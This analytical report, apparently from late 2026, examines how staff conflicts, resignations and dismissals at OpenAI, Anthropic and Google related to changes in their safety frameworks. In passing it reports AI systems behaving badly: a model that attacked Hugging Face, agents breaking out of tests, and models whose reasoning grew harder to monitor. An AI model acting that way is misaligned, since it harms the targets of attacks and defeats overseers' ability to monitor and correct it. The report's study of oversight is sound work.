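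A researcher who moves between existing developers does not add a competitor but can narrow the gap between them. Someone who knows which training methods failed at one company can save another company months of experiments. Such moves may also spread safety methods, as Leike's move to Anthropic probably did. The number of leading developers and the gap between them are separate questions for a forecaster, and most departures affect only the gap.

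### How often a departure produces a leading company

Anthropic is a misleading guide to what happens when senior researchers leave, because its success is the reason people study its origins. A fairer comparison includes companies that began with similar ambitions and then faded. Three well-funded ones lost their leaders to larger companies in 2024:

- Inflection, founded by the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman with Reid Hoffman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft hired Suleyman and most of the staff in March.
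- Adept, founded by a former OpenAI vice president, David Luan, and former Google researchers. Amazon hired Luan and part of the team in June.
- Character.AI, founded by Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had left Google when it would not release their chatbot. Google hired both of them back in August.

In each case the larger company also paid for a licence to the start-up's technology. The founders and investors avoided a complete loss, but each deal effectively removed an independent developer of advanced models. Character.AI's founders returned to Google, the company they had left.

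Adding these three to xAI, Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab gives seven companies. One of them, Anthropic, had clearly overtaken the company its founders left by late 2026, a rate of

1 ÷ 7 ≈ 14%.

With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from less than 1% to about 58%. Some of the seven are still young, and xAI could still use SpaceX's resources to catch up. Dean's start-up is too new to include.

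The true rate is probably below 14%, because all seven companies were prominent enough to attract large investments. Researchers who started small companies and failed are much harder to find, and many who leave in anger never start a company. The figure also describes ambitious new companies better than it does leadership conflicts, since Suleyman's exit from Google was not clearly a protest and Musk founded xAI years after his quarrel with OpenAI.

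The seven cases also suggest that when a group leaves, its recent experience and whether it stays together matter. Anthropic's seven founders had recently built the most advanced language model of its kind, left together, and were all still at the company when it went public. Thinking Machines Lab also began with an experienced group but lost part of it within a year, and xAI lost every co-founder except Musk. Money alone was not enough for success, since Inflection had raised more than $1 billion before its leaders went to Microsoft.

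## Staff revolt at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026

Few employees can start a rival developer, as Anthropic's founders did, because doing so now takes billions of dollars. Most people who disagree with their company can only argue internally, sign a public letter, or resign and say why. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic did all three in 2026, and both companies changed some of their policies during the same months.

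### From the February resignations to the July letter

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both companies quit in the second week of February and warned publicly about the risks of AI. The resignation post of one of them, Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, drew about a million views, according to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a blog post about a much more widely read resignation that September.

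Later in February, employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in its dispute with the Pentagon over "all lawful purposes" terms. Their employers stood to gain business if Anthropic lost it, so the signatories were probably more concerned about how the military would use AI than about which company won the contract. According to Curi's *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (2026), researchers at Anthropic later complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Curi doesn't explain how, and Anthropic's leaders had already refused the terms, so it is hard to tell how much difference the researchers made.

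The largest letter of the year was *Pacing the Frontier*, published on 28 July. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. OpenAI employees made up 394 of the signatories, according to Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that three former employees published in October. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees earlier in the year, so the share who signed was roughly

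394 ÷ 4,500 ≈ 9%.

The true share may be lower, because the company was hiring quickly. In 2023, more than 95% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter demanding Altman's return. They were defending a popular boss and the value of their own shares, and they threatened to leave. The July signatories addressed their request to the government rather than their employers, so executives could endorse it without giving anything up.

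### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September in seven posts on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and usually most expensive stage of building a language model. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote.

Coxon argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon did not accuse either company of faking that work. Coxon thought researchers could see the dangers and carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build AI that improves itself.

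Coxon's resignation is weak evidence about Anthropic's conduct up to that point. He had worked there for only four months, and he told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what it would do later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners."

His sincerity is harder to question. He left Anthropic two months before his first equity there would have vested. He also still held equity in OpenAI, and if people believed him, its value could only fall. OpenAI had promised in 2024 not to cancel the vested equity of former employees who criticised it. Without that promise, his posts might have cost him those shares too.

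Coxon's first post had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Jan Leike's 2024 criticism of OpenAI received. paddo attributes the difference to the response from people who still worked at the companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence." Two other Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." At OpenAI, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called for "extreme caution," and two members of the safety staff said that AI developers should slow down.

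These endorsements turned one person's exit into a staff revolt. Mowshowitz called the response a preference cascade, in which people voice an opinion they had kept private once they see others doing so. That is a plausible explanation for the number of views, but not the only one. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive article 18 minutes before Coxon's first post. News of AI agents breaking out of tests had also been building since July, so the public was more receptive than it had been in February.

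Some of Coxon's critics did not think AI was safe. The Pentagon rejected his warning, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). But the security experts in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall, 2026) thought the incidents already on record called for tighter oversight, not panic. Their position does not depend on Hubinger's personal estimate of 10%.

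### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to audit the incident. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

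OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three researchers it dismissed "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures," according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). Anonymous sources told The Wall Street Journal that the researchers had shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Sinkewicz's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (2026). A week later, OpenAI described a pattern of misconduct with several violations but did not disclose specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face attack, Forlini reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The company has denied retaliating, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety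 Researchers* (2026).

The researchers say that OpenAI punished them for being outspoken about safety, as Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reported. Each had a different story about the conduct in question:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him, verbally and not in writing, that it was dismissing him over how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
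- Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. OpenAI had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
- Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep advanced models monitorable, meaning that people can still follow a model's reasoning and catch bad behaviour. He said that he checked with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before he shared them.

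All three also denied leaking to The Information, which had reported on 1 September that OpenAI's Astra model might be harder to monitor. They said the article had damaged their own work.

The two sides mainly disagree about whether the researchers' actions were allowed. The researchers do not deny the contact with METR, the sharing of edited documents or the opened email. They say that they acted within OpenAI's rules at the time, and that the company was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation as it took place. Both sides could have been sincere, with managers believing that the three were careless with secrets and the three believing that they were doing their jobs. OpenAI could settle much of the dispute by stating which rule each person broke, although employers often avoid doing this for legal reasons.

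Retaliation is plausible because all three people worked on safety, their alleged offences were unrelated, and OpenAI dismissed them together. Such a mix of allegations could come from an employer looking for reasons to remove outspoken staff, or from an ordinary leak investigation that went through many employees' messages and found several problems.

Other facts count against the idea that OpenAI wanted to get rid of safety work in general. In the same week, the company shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed OpenAI's safety tests. It also kept working with METR after the dismissals. The dismissals may have been retaliation, but the public evidence does not prove it.

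The dismissals can frighten other employees whatever OpenAI's motive was. Employees who do not know what Korbak did wrong have to guess how much they may tell an outside evaluator, and it is safest for them to say very little. In their joint letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak and colleagues put more weight on this problem than on their own treatment. They asked the company to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

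### Robinson's resignation and Bengio's appeal

By 3 October David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, had also quit. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarised the essay in The Atlantic in which he explained why. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error," and that this approach no longer works because AI has become too capable. He wanted AI developers to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup and slow planning prevent a single human mistake from causing a disaster. He described his former colleagues as smart and well-meaning, but thought that rushing from one launch to the next kept them from being careful enough.

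OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving its live monitoring of models. Robinson's resignation became public two days after the dismissals, but he had probably decided to leave before them, since an essay for a national magazine usually takes more than two days to write and edit.

On 8 October, the day the three dismissed researchers published their letter, Yoshua Bengio went further in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, the technique behind today's AI models, urged safety-minded employees to quit the leading developers.

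### Why researchers had leverage

Curi traces the researchers' influence to their scarcity. Competition for them in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars.

The same competition has also given researchers other advantages. Many have favourable vesting schedules, so they can leave without giving up as much equity. They can post freely on X about their employers and the industry, a habit that dates from when these companies were small research organisations that valued openness. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. The source was anonymous, but an investor has little reason to exaggerate the power of the company's employees.

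Safety staff probably have less of this leverage than the people who train the models. OpenAI reportedly broke up its Preparedness team weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The Next Web observed that the team existed to anticipate this kind of event. Two months later the company dismissed three safety researchers at once. A company can more easily release a model without a particular safety researcher than train one without its pretraining experts. Safety staff therefore have the most influence when researchers such as Coxon and Pachocki share their concerns.

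The threat to leave was also weaker in 2026 than in 2023, when Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's whole team. A researcher who thinks OpenAI is careless can move to Anthropic, as Leike did. But Coxon had made that move and concluded that both companies were at fault. A researcher who objects to the whole industry cannot pressure one company by joining another. Researchers may lose more leverage as AI systems do more of the research, because a developer that needs fewer people has less reason to worry about losing them.

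### What staff asked for and what changed

People inside and outside the companies have linked four changes to staff pressure. The table shows what kind of evidence supports each link.

| Change | Evidence that staff influenced it | Main rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman cancelled a political donation (reported in September) | Anonymous employees; researchers' public criticism | Public backlash against AI |
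| OpenAI supported bills in Illinois and California | Anonymous employees; a company spokesperson gave a different reason | Expected regulation; more capable models |
| Executives called for a slowdown (September) | Amodei's named statement; wording shared with the staff letter | Safety incidents; executives' own earlier alarm |
| Developers admitted outside evaluators (October and November) | Company documents for the access, but only indirect evidence of staff influence | Safety incidents; earlier outside testing; government pressure |

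#### The donation and the state bills

Brockman, OpenAI's president, scrapped a plan to give another $25 million to a political group that supports the AI industry after some researchers openly criticised the group. Employees told Curi that they had helped turn OpenAI away from opposing regulation and the candidates who favoured it. But Curi does not quote Brockman on his reasons, and Brockman may have decided that the group had become a liability as voters grew more hostile to AI.

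Staff pressure is still a good explanation for the cancelled donation, since the critics had a specific target and Brockman could satisfy them without harming the business. Their victory was limited because the first donation still stood.

The case is weaker for the bills. OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits of AI companies. Researchers and other employees told Curi they had pushed the company to work with state lawmakers. OpenAI's spokesperson acknowledged "a lot of debate" inside the company but said its positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology.

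An anonymous source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI in policy debates. Because the source was complaining, the remark supports the employees' account, which might otherwise seem like boasting. A White House official disagreed with the source's low opinion of OpenAI and called the company an incredible partner.

Executives also had their own reason to support the bills. According to Curi's sources, they had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape the rules in their favour. OpenAI's late endorsement in California fits this explanation, since a company gains little by opposing a bill it expects to pass. It would also fit the explanation that employees eventually won a long internal argument. The available evidence does not show which explanation is correct, and both may be.

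#### The September calls for a slowdown

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. The next day he told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Altman, Hassabis and Musk backed his call for a slowdown.

The title of Amodei's essay is the best documentary evidence of staff influence. He adopted the employees' term "pacing" and almost the exact title of their July letter. Korbak and colleagues credit Wang with coining the term, which the letter then made popular. Amodei may also have found it easier to call for a slowdown once hundreds of people at rival companies had done so.

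Coxon's resignation is less likely to have caused the essay. According to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman and other OpenAI leaders had said days before Coxon quit that AI was entering a frightening and uncontrollable phase. Four chief executives joined the launch within a single news cycle, which suggests that preparations had begun earlier. Amodei opened the essay with self-improving AI systems and the attack on Hugging Face, two concerns he would have had anyway. The resignation probably had more effect on how much attention the essay received than on whether Amodei wrote it.

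Amodei also proposed much less than Coxon had asked for. Coxon thought the danger might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and that a private company should not make that decision. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress," and he left Anthropic to set its own pace. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement with Coxon had required no sacrifice and changed nothing. But paddo wrote this one day after the essay came out, a month before Anthropic gave outside evaluators the access Amodei had proposed.

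#### Outside evaluators

Altman promised on 12 September to give independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees', according to Korbak and colleagues. In their October letter, they urged OpenAI to keep this promise and not to use the dismissals as a pretext for ending its work with METR.

Anthropic acted first, admitting six METR staff in October. Under the terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's November agreements limit METR and the other three evaluators to an agreed scope, and allow OpenAI to redact confidential information and ask the evaluators to delay publication. The dismissed researchers therefore got the continued partnership with METR they had asked for, but "an agreed scope" may be narrower than the access Altman had promised.

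Outside evaluation was already expanding before the July letter. By June, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence about the risk of losing control of AI agents. OpenAI had also described how outside assessments shaped its decisions about releasing models. After the Hugging Face attack, Democrats in the House of Representatives demanded answers from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such attacks. OpenAI and Anthropic then signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures on 29 September. These pressures would probably have brought in more evaluators even if no employee had signed a letter.

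Staff did help make the evaluations work. METR needed someone inside OpenAI to answer technical questions about the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak answered them. The dismissals may also have helped METR keep its role, though this is speculative. After the three had publicly warned that OpenAI might drop METR, dropping it would have seemed to prove them right.

### Staying or leaving

Miles Brundage made the case for leaving in October 2024, when he quit OpenAI after more than six years. He had led a team that thought about policy for very capable AI. According to Fortune (2024), he said that OpenAI had increasingly restricted what he could publish, and that people often dismiss warnings about AI as hype when they come from the industry. Coxon's experience supports the second point, because he could tell Axios that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which a current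 employee cannot say.

The dismissals strengthen the case for leaving. Employees who stay to influence a company can lose their jobs overnight, and fear of dismissal may keep them quiet. Their presence can also make the company look more responsible than it is.

Researchers who stay have access to models and evidence that nobody outside can see. Before his dismissal, Korbak was investigating why the reasoning of OpenAI's Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. An outsider could hardly have done that and might not have known there was a problem. Employees can also confirm what a departing colleague says. Coxon's warning drew much of its force from Hubinger, Marks and Benton, who could vouch for it because they still worked at Anthropic.

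Whether a safety researcher should leave also depends on who would replace them. Suppose the researcher does ten units of useful safety work a year and a replacement would do seven. If the company hires the replacement, it loses three units a year, so the move is worthwhile if the researcher does more than three elsewhere. If the company leaves the post empty, the researcher has to do more than ten. OpenAI has closed or split up several of its safety teams since 2024, so a departing researcher there can't assume the company will fill the post.

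A pretraining researcher who thinks AI is advancing too fast helps speed it up by staying. Leaving slows the company slightly, even if it finds a replacement, because pretraining researchers are scarce. The argument for leaving is therefore much stronger for someone like Coxon than for someone like Korbak.

Bengio's advice seems too broad for this reason. If only safety-minded people followed it, the developers would lose many of the staff who check their models but keep most of those who build them. A large enough exit might slow the companies, but many model builders would have to leave too, and only about 9% of OpenAI's employees signed even the July letter, which asked far less of them. Safety researchers have better reason to leave once managers routinely refuse their requests, as happened to the Superalignment team, or forbid them to talk to outside evaluators.

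Employees can also threaten to quit together unless the company meets a specific demand. OpenAI's staff did this successfully in 2023, when they demanded their chief executive's return and could move to Microsoft. A similar threat over safety would need a demand that managers could meet and outsiders could check, such as full access for METR. It would also need signatures from enough of the researchers the company could not replace.

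## Whether the conflicts caused the changes

Several of the changes of 2026 followed staff pressure, but they also followed safety incidents, new laws and growing competition, so it is hard to tell which of these caused them. The same is true of the earlier cases. A conflict can come just before a change without causing it, and companies also revise their safety promises when there is no conflict.

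### The five cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Who had decisive power | Time to resolution | Effect on safety commitments | Effect on competition | Whether the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google staff protest, 2018 | A Pentagon contract | Managers, who needed their AI researchers | About 3 months | New ban on AI for weapons | Small; other contractors took over | Until February 2025 |
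| OpenAI board fight, 2023 | Directors' distrust of Altman | Employees and Microsoft | 5 days | No written promise changed, but oversight weakened | Failed merger talks; contributed to later departures | Yes |
| End of Superalignment, 2024 | Disputes over priorities and computing power | Executives who allocated the chips | 10 months from pledge to closure | Team closed; OpenAI reinterpreted its 20% pledge | Leike joined Anthropic; Sutskever founded a company | Yes |
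| Founders' exits, 2018 to 2024 | Disputes over control and direction | The founders and their investors | Months to raise money, but 5 years before Musk founded xAI | Anthropic's safety policy, which rivals appear to have imitated | Large; Anthropic became a leading developer | Yes for Anthropic; unclear for the others |
| Staff revolt, 2026 | Safety incidents and fear of self-improving AI | Executives, under pressure from several sides | Unresolved | Outside evaluators; calls for a slowdown | None visible yet | Too early to tell |

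Each outcome depended on who controlled something the company could not quickly replace, such as researchers, chips or money. Changes in who works where have proved harder to undo than written promises, because a company can rewrite a promise on its own but needs a departed team's agreement to bring it back. Altman's return and Anthropic's founding still shape the industry, whereas Google withdrew its pledge and OpenAI reinterpreted its own.

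Conflicts that changed nothing are harder to find, so these five cases probably make conflicts seem more important than they are. A useful comparison is with the safety commitments that developers revised in the ordinary course of business.

### Revisions of the safety frameworks

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities and the safeguards the company intends to use once a model has them. Between January 2025 and early December 2026, Anthropic issued seven new versions, Google three and OpenAI one. OpenAI also announced another rewrite.

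#### Anthropic

Anthropic made the biggest retreat. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures in place to keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that unconditional promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

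Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in two situations. If it is clearly ahead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will wait until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither promise applies if the race is close and a competitor at that level cannot make such an argument.

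The new version also added regular risk reports and outside reviews of some of them. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request such reviews and approve the reviewers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* concluded that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow, but warned that other developers might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

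Anthropic cited a collective action problem as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the cautious one would lose influence. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen," so it was acting on a prediction about its rivals.

Safety researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI resigned about two weeks before version 3.0 took effect. Their resignations almost certainly did not cause the new version, because two weeks is very little time to rewrite the whole policy and get the board's approval.

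Anthropic's smaller revisions strengthened some commitments and weakened others. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes, but dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level in advance. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard had to cover, saying that model theft by employees did not significantly affect the risks in question. In July 2026 it stopped giving all regular-clearance staff the unredacted risk reports and promised them to at least 200 employees instead. This reduced the number of people inside the company who could notice a misleading public report. Anthropic cited the sensitivity of the information and the company's growth.

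No new version followed Coxon's resignation in September. On 2 December, Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as current.

#### Google DeepMind

Google mostly strengthened its framework, and no known leadership conflict over model safety preceded any of the three revisions. Version 2.0 set out an approach to deceptive alignment, the risk that a model only pretends to share its developers' aims. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* dates that version to 4 February 2025, the day Google withdrew its pledge on weapons. Google therefore tightened one safety commitment and abandoned another on the same day, so it is hard to attribute both to a general change in its attitude to safety.

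Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 with new categories of risk. Google DeepMind said it wanted to stay ahead of risks as models became more capable (SiliconANGLE, 2025). In April 2026, version 3.1 added a lower set of thresholds for harm that is "significant but not severe," according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). Version 3.1 also recommended stronger protection against insiders, whom Anthropic had partly excluded from its own standard eleven months earlier. Google employees were also protesting in April 2026, but about military contracts.

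#### OpenAI

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped its rule against releasing any model rated above "medium" risk, Fortune (2025) reported. It also reserved the right to adjust its safety requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). Some experts praised the update for its clearer risk categories and greater attention to models that copy themselves or evade safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed its coverage of misaligned models used inside the company, but found the safeguards too vague to commit OpenAI to much.

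OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) attributed the update to a sharper focus on the most important risks and a growing need for real-world safeguards. No new conflict came immediately before the update. But Leike, Sutskever and many other people concerned with long-term risk had left in 2024, so there were fewer senior people to object. The comparison group is imperfect because an earlier conflict can still affect a later revision.

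#### How often a revision follows by chance

Developers revise their frameworks so often that a revision following a conflict may be a coincidence. For about 58% of the dates from 1 January 2025 to 6 September 2026, Anthropic published a new version within the next 90 days. The figure is about 35% for Google and about 15% for OpenAI, or 29% if the rewrite announced in August 2026 counts. The period ends on 6 September because later dates did not have a full 90 days of follow-up by early December.

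Suppose that a conflict which really affected safety policy would lead to a revision within 90 days 80% of the time. A revision at Anthropic soon after a conflict would then multiply the odds that the conflict mattered by

0.80 ÷ 0.58 ≈ 1.4.

The order of events alone is weak evidence. It should move someone who was 50% confident that the conflict mattered to just under 60%. The content of the revision matters more. For example, Anthropic's May 2026 version came about three months after the February resignations, but its main change redefined a threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

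### Rival explanations

Competition best explains the two largest retreats, OpenAI's in 2025 and Anthropic's in 2026, because both companies wrote conditions about rivals' behaviour into their policies. It also helps explain why Google withdrew its weapons pledge. Companies have a reason to blame competitors for decisions they wanted to make anyway, but these written conditions make the explanation more credible than a general complaint about a race would.

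Money could explain why OpenAI closed or reorganised its safety teams. The Next Web reported that Altman had told staff to cut back on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT before a stock market listing. OpenAI also shut down Sora, its video app, so safety teams were not the only ones affected. But investors do not always react badly to caution. When Anthropic announced on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying its next model, its shares closed 15.9% higher, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though other news may have moved the price that day.

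Governments have pushed developers toward both looser and stricter policies. The Pentagon wanted fewer restrictions on military use, while lawmakers in California and the European Union required more documentation of risks. In May, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices matched the new laws (OpenAI, 2026). It would probably have published the framework without any pressure from its staff.

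New evidence about models explains OpenAI's measures of August 2026 better than staff pressure does. On 7 August, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in its Astra model. Eleven days later, it announced that it was rewriting its framework. By then, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026), it had paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold.

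OpenAI also began to require monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing power needed for its most capable training runs. It had not monitored the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do. The requirement applies only to certain work, so it takes less than the fifth of OpenAI's computing power that the company had promised in 2023. Still, the attack and a few days of test results led OpenAI to commit computing power to safety within weeks, while the Superalignment team had asked for it for ten months with little success.

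Google also restricted a model that autumn. On 30 September it withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the public over safety concerns (Digital Journal, *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*, 2026). No revolt by Google's staff is known to have demanded this.

The Hugging Face attack makes it harder to tell whether the employee revolt caused the changes in 2026, because the attack alarmed both employees and executives. Staff would have signed letters and executives would have tightened safeguards even if neither group had influenced the other. The attack is therefore what statisticians call a *common cause* of the letters and the safeguards. Showing that the revolt had its own effect would require finding a change that the attack alone would not have produced.

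### When the policy causes the conflict

Sometimes a planned policy change provokes a departure, and outsiders mistake the departure for the cause of the change. This reverse causation is easy to miss because companies usually tell their staff about a plan before they tell the public. An employee may object and resign a few weeks before the company announces the policy, so the public learns of the resignation first.

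The end of the Superalignment team fits this pattern in part. Managers had spent months refusing the team's requests for chips before Leike resigned, so he left because of OpenAI's priorities. His exit left the team without a leader and probably hastened its closure. The AGI Readiness team is a clearer example, since its closure led to Rosie Campbell's departure.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite could be another example. The safety researcher who resigned two weeks earlier was possibly reacting to a draft, but only the dates suggest this. A resignation letter that mentioned the draft would be much better evidence.

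The dates are even less helpful at Google. In late August, Darth Sahara (2026) reported in *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* that about 90 people who assess Gemini's risks would move from DeepMind to Google's public policy division in September. Demis Hassabis gave up daily management of DeepMind, also in August. The transfer might have caused a dispute among executives, resulted from one, or had nothing to do with Hassabis's new job.

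Internal documents could separate these possibilities:

- Dated drafts would show whether a policy existed before the conflict and whether managers changed it afterwards. Anthropic should have such records, because its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose each revision, and the board approves it after consulting the trust.
- Budget records would show when a team lost resources. OpenAI's quarterly allocations could settle whether the Superalignment team was short of chips from the start or lost ground after Sutskever stopped coming to work.
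- Resignation letters and messages from the time would show which decision people objected to. They are more reliable than interviews given years later, when people know how events turned out.

A conflict probably did not shape a policy that matches a draft written before the conflict began, but it probably mattered if managers reopened a settled decision after staff objected, as Google's managers did over Maven in 2018. Outsiders rarely see the internal documents that would show this unless a lawsuit makes them public, as happened with OpenAI's 2023 board fight, so the evidence on that conflict is unusually good.

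### How strong the evidence is in each case

In the grades below, *strong* means the change probably would not have happened when it did without the conflict, and the main other explanations fit the evidence poorly. *Partial* means the conflict probably affected the timing or form of a change that other pressures were already producing. *Weak* means other pressures are enough to explain the change.

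**The evidence that the 2018 staff protest led to Google's pledge is strong.** Money and government demand gave Google reasons to keep working for the Pentagon, and its managers had defended the contract for months. These pressures worked against the pledge, so the protest is by far the best explanation for it. No staff conflict is known to have caused Google to withdraw the pledge in 2025.

The evidence that OpenAI's 2023 board fight caused later changes is strong for the board's membership but weak for the company's written safety commitments. Altman would have been chief executive in December 2023 even if the directors had never voted to remove him. But the fight changed the board, which lost three directors who had been willing to remove him, and no other explanation accounts for all three leaving that week. OpenAI did not rewrite any safety commitment as part of the settlement. It adopted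 a weaker framework seventeen months later, by which time competition alone could explain the change.

Leadership conflict appears to have been a partial cause of the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team in 2024. OpenAI closed the team within days of the resignations of its leaders, Sutskever and Leike, which suggests that their exit affected the timing. But the team's shortage of chips may have come before the conflict, and since OpenAI later closed similar teams, Superalignment might not have survived even if they had stayed.

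**The evidence that conflict caused the founders' exits is strong for Anthropic but partial for the group.** Seven colleagues left OpenAI together over its direction and founded Anthropic before ChatGPT had made such companies easy to finance. Without the disagreement, they would have had much less reason to leave a leading developer. The link is weaker for xAI, which Musk founded five years after his quarrel at OpenAI, when ChatGPT's success had given him a new reason to enter the market. Murati and Sutskever could also have raised large sums in 2024 without a quarrel. The evidence that Anthropic's safety policy led rivals to write their own is also partial.

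The evidence that the 2026 staff revolt caused the changes is weak overall and partial for Brockman's decision to cancel his political donation. The Hugging Face attack does not obviously explain that decision, although public hostility to AI might. The outside evaluators and the calls for a slowdown have too many other possible explanations to be rated higher than weak.

Anthropic's delay of its next model could still change the grade for 2026. The company postponed the first stage of training by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that it had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including people from the teams that build its models. These steps are a bigger commitment than an essay, and they are close to what the critics had wanted. Coxon had spoken at a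 protest outside Anthropic's headquarters eleven days earlier.

Amodei said the decision was not a response to any specific incident. METR's November finding that Anthropic's development had sped up was reason enough to slow down. The company had also been considering its speed for some time. In a roadmap dated 19 October, it planned a policy on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). That roadmap came after Coxon's resignation, so it does not rule out staff influence. An internal plan for a delay from before September would be evidence against staff influence. A record of managers choosing the delay to keep researchers from leaving would justify at least a partial grade.

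## What prediction markets and forecasting platforms expected

Before OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, at least one prediction market covered whether he would keep his job. It opened in September 2023 on Manifold, where people trade with play money. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 12/4/23* (2023) reports that the probability held steady through October and collapsed on the day of the dismissal. The market suggests that some forecasters did consider leadership conflict, although its traders had no warning of the dismissal.

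The real-money contracts came later. CoinDesk's *OpenAI CEO Drama Makes a Market for Blockchain Betters* (2023) reported that traders on Polymarket, a cryptocurrency-based platform, put more than $250,000 into contracts about OpenAI over the weekend after the dismissal. Kalshi is an exchange supervised by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2023) dates the certification of Kalshi's contract on OpenAI's chief executive to Monday 20 November, three days after the dismissal.

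### Prices during the 2023 crisis

Late on Sunday night, just after the directors had hired Emmett Shear, Polymarket traders gave Altman a 10% chance of returning. Over the next 24 hours, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit. The price was as low as 18% in the middle of Monday, then hovered around 50%, and was 55% late that night, according to CoinDesk's *Polymarket Traders Betting on Sam Altman's Fate Have Become Bipolar* (2023). The directors agreed to take Altman back about a day later.

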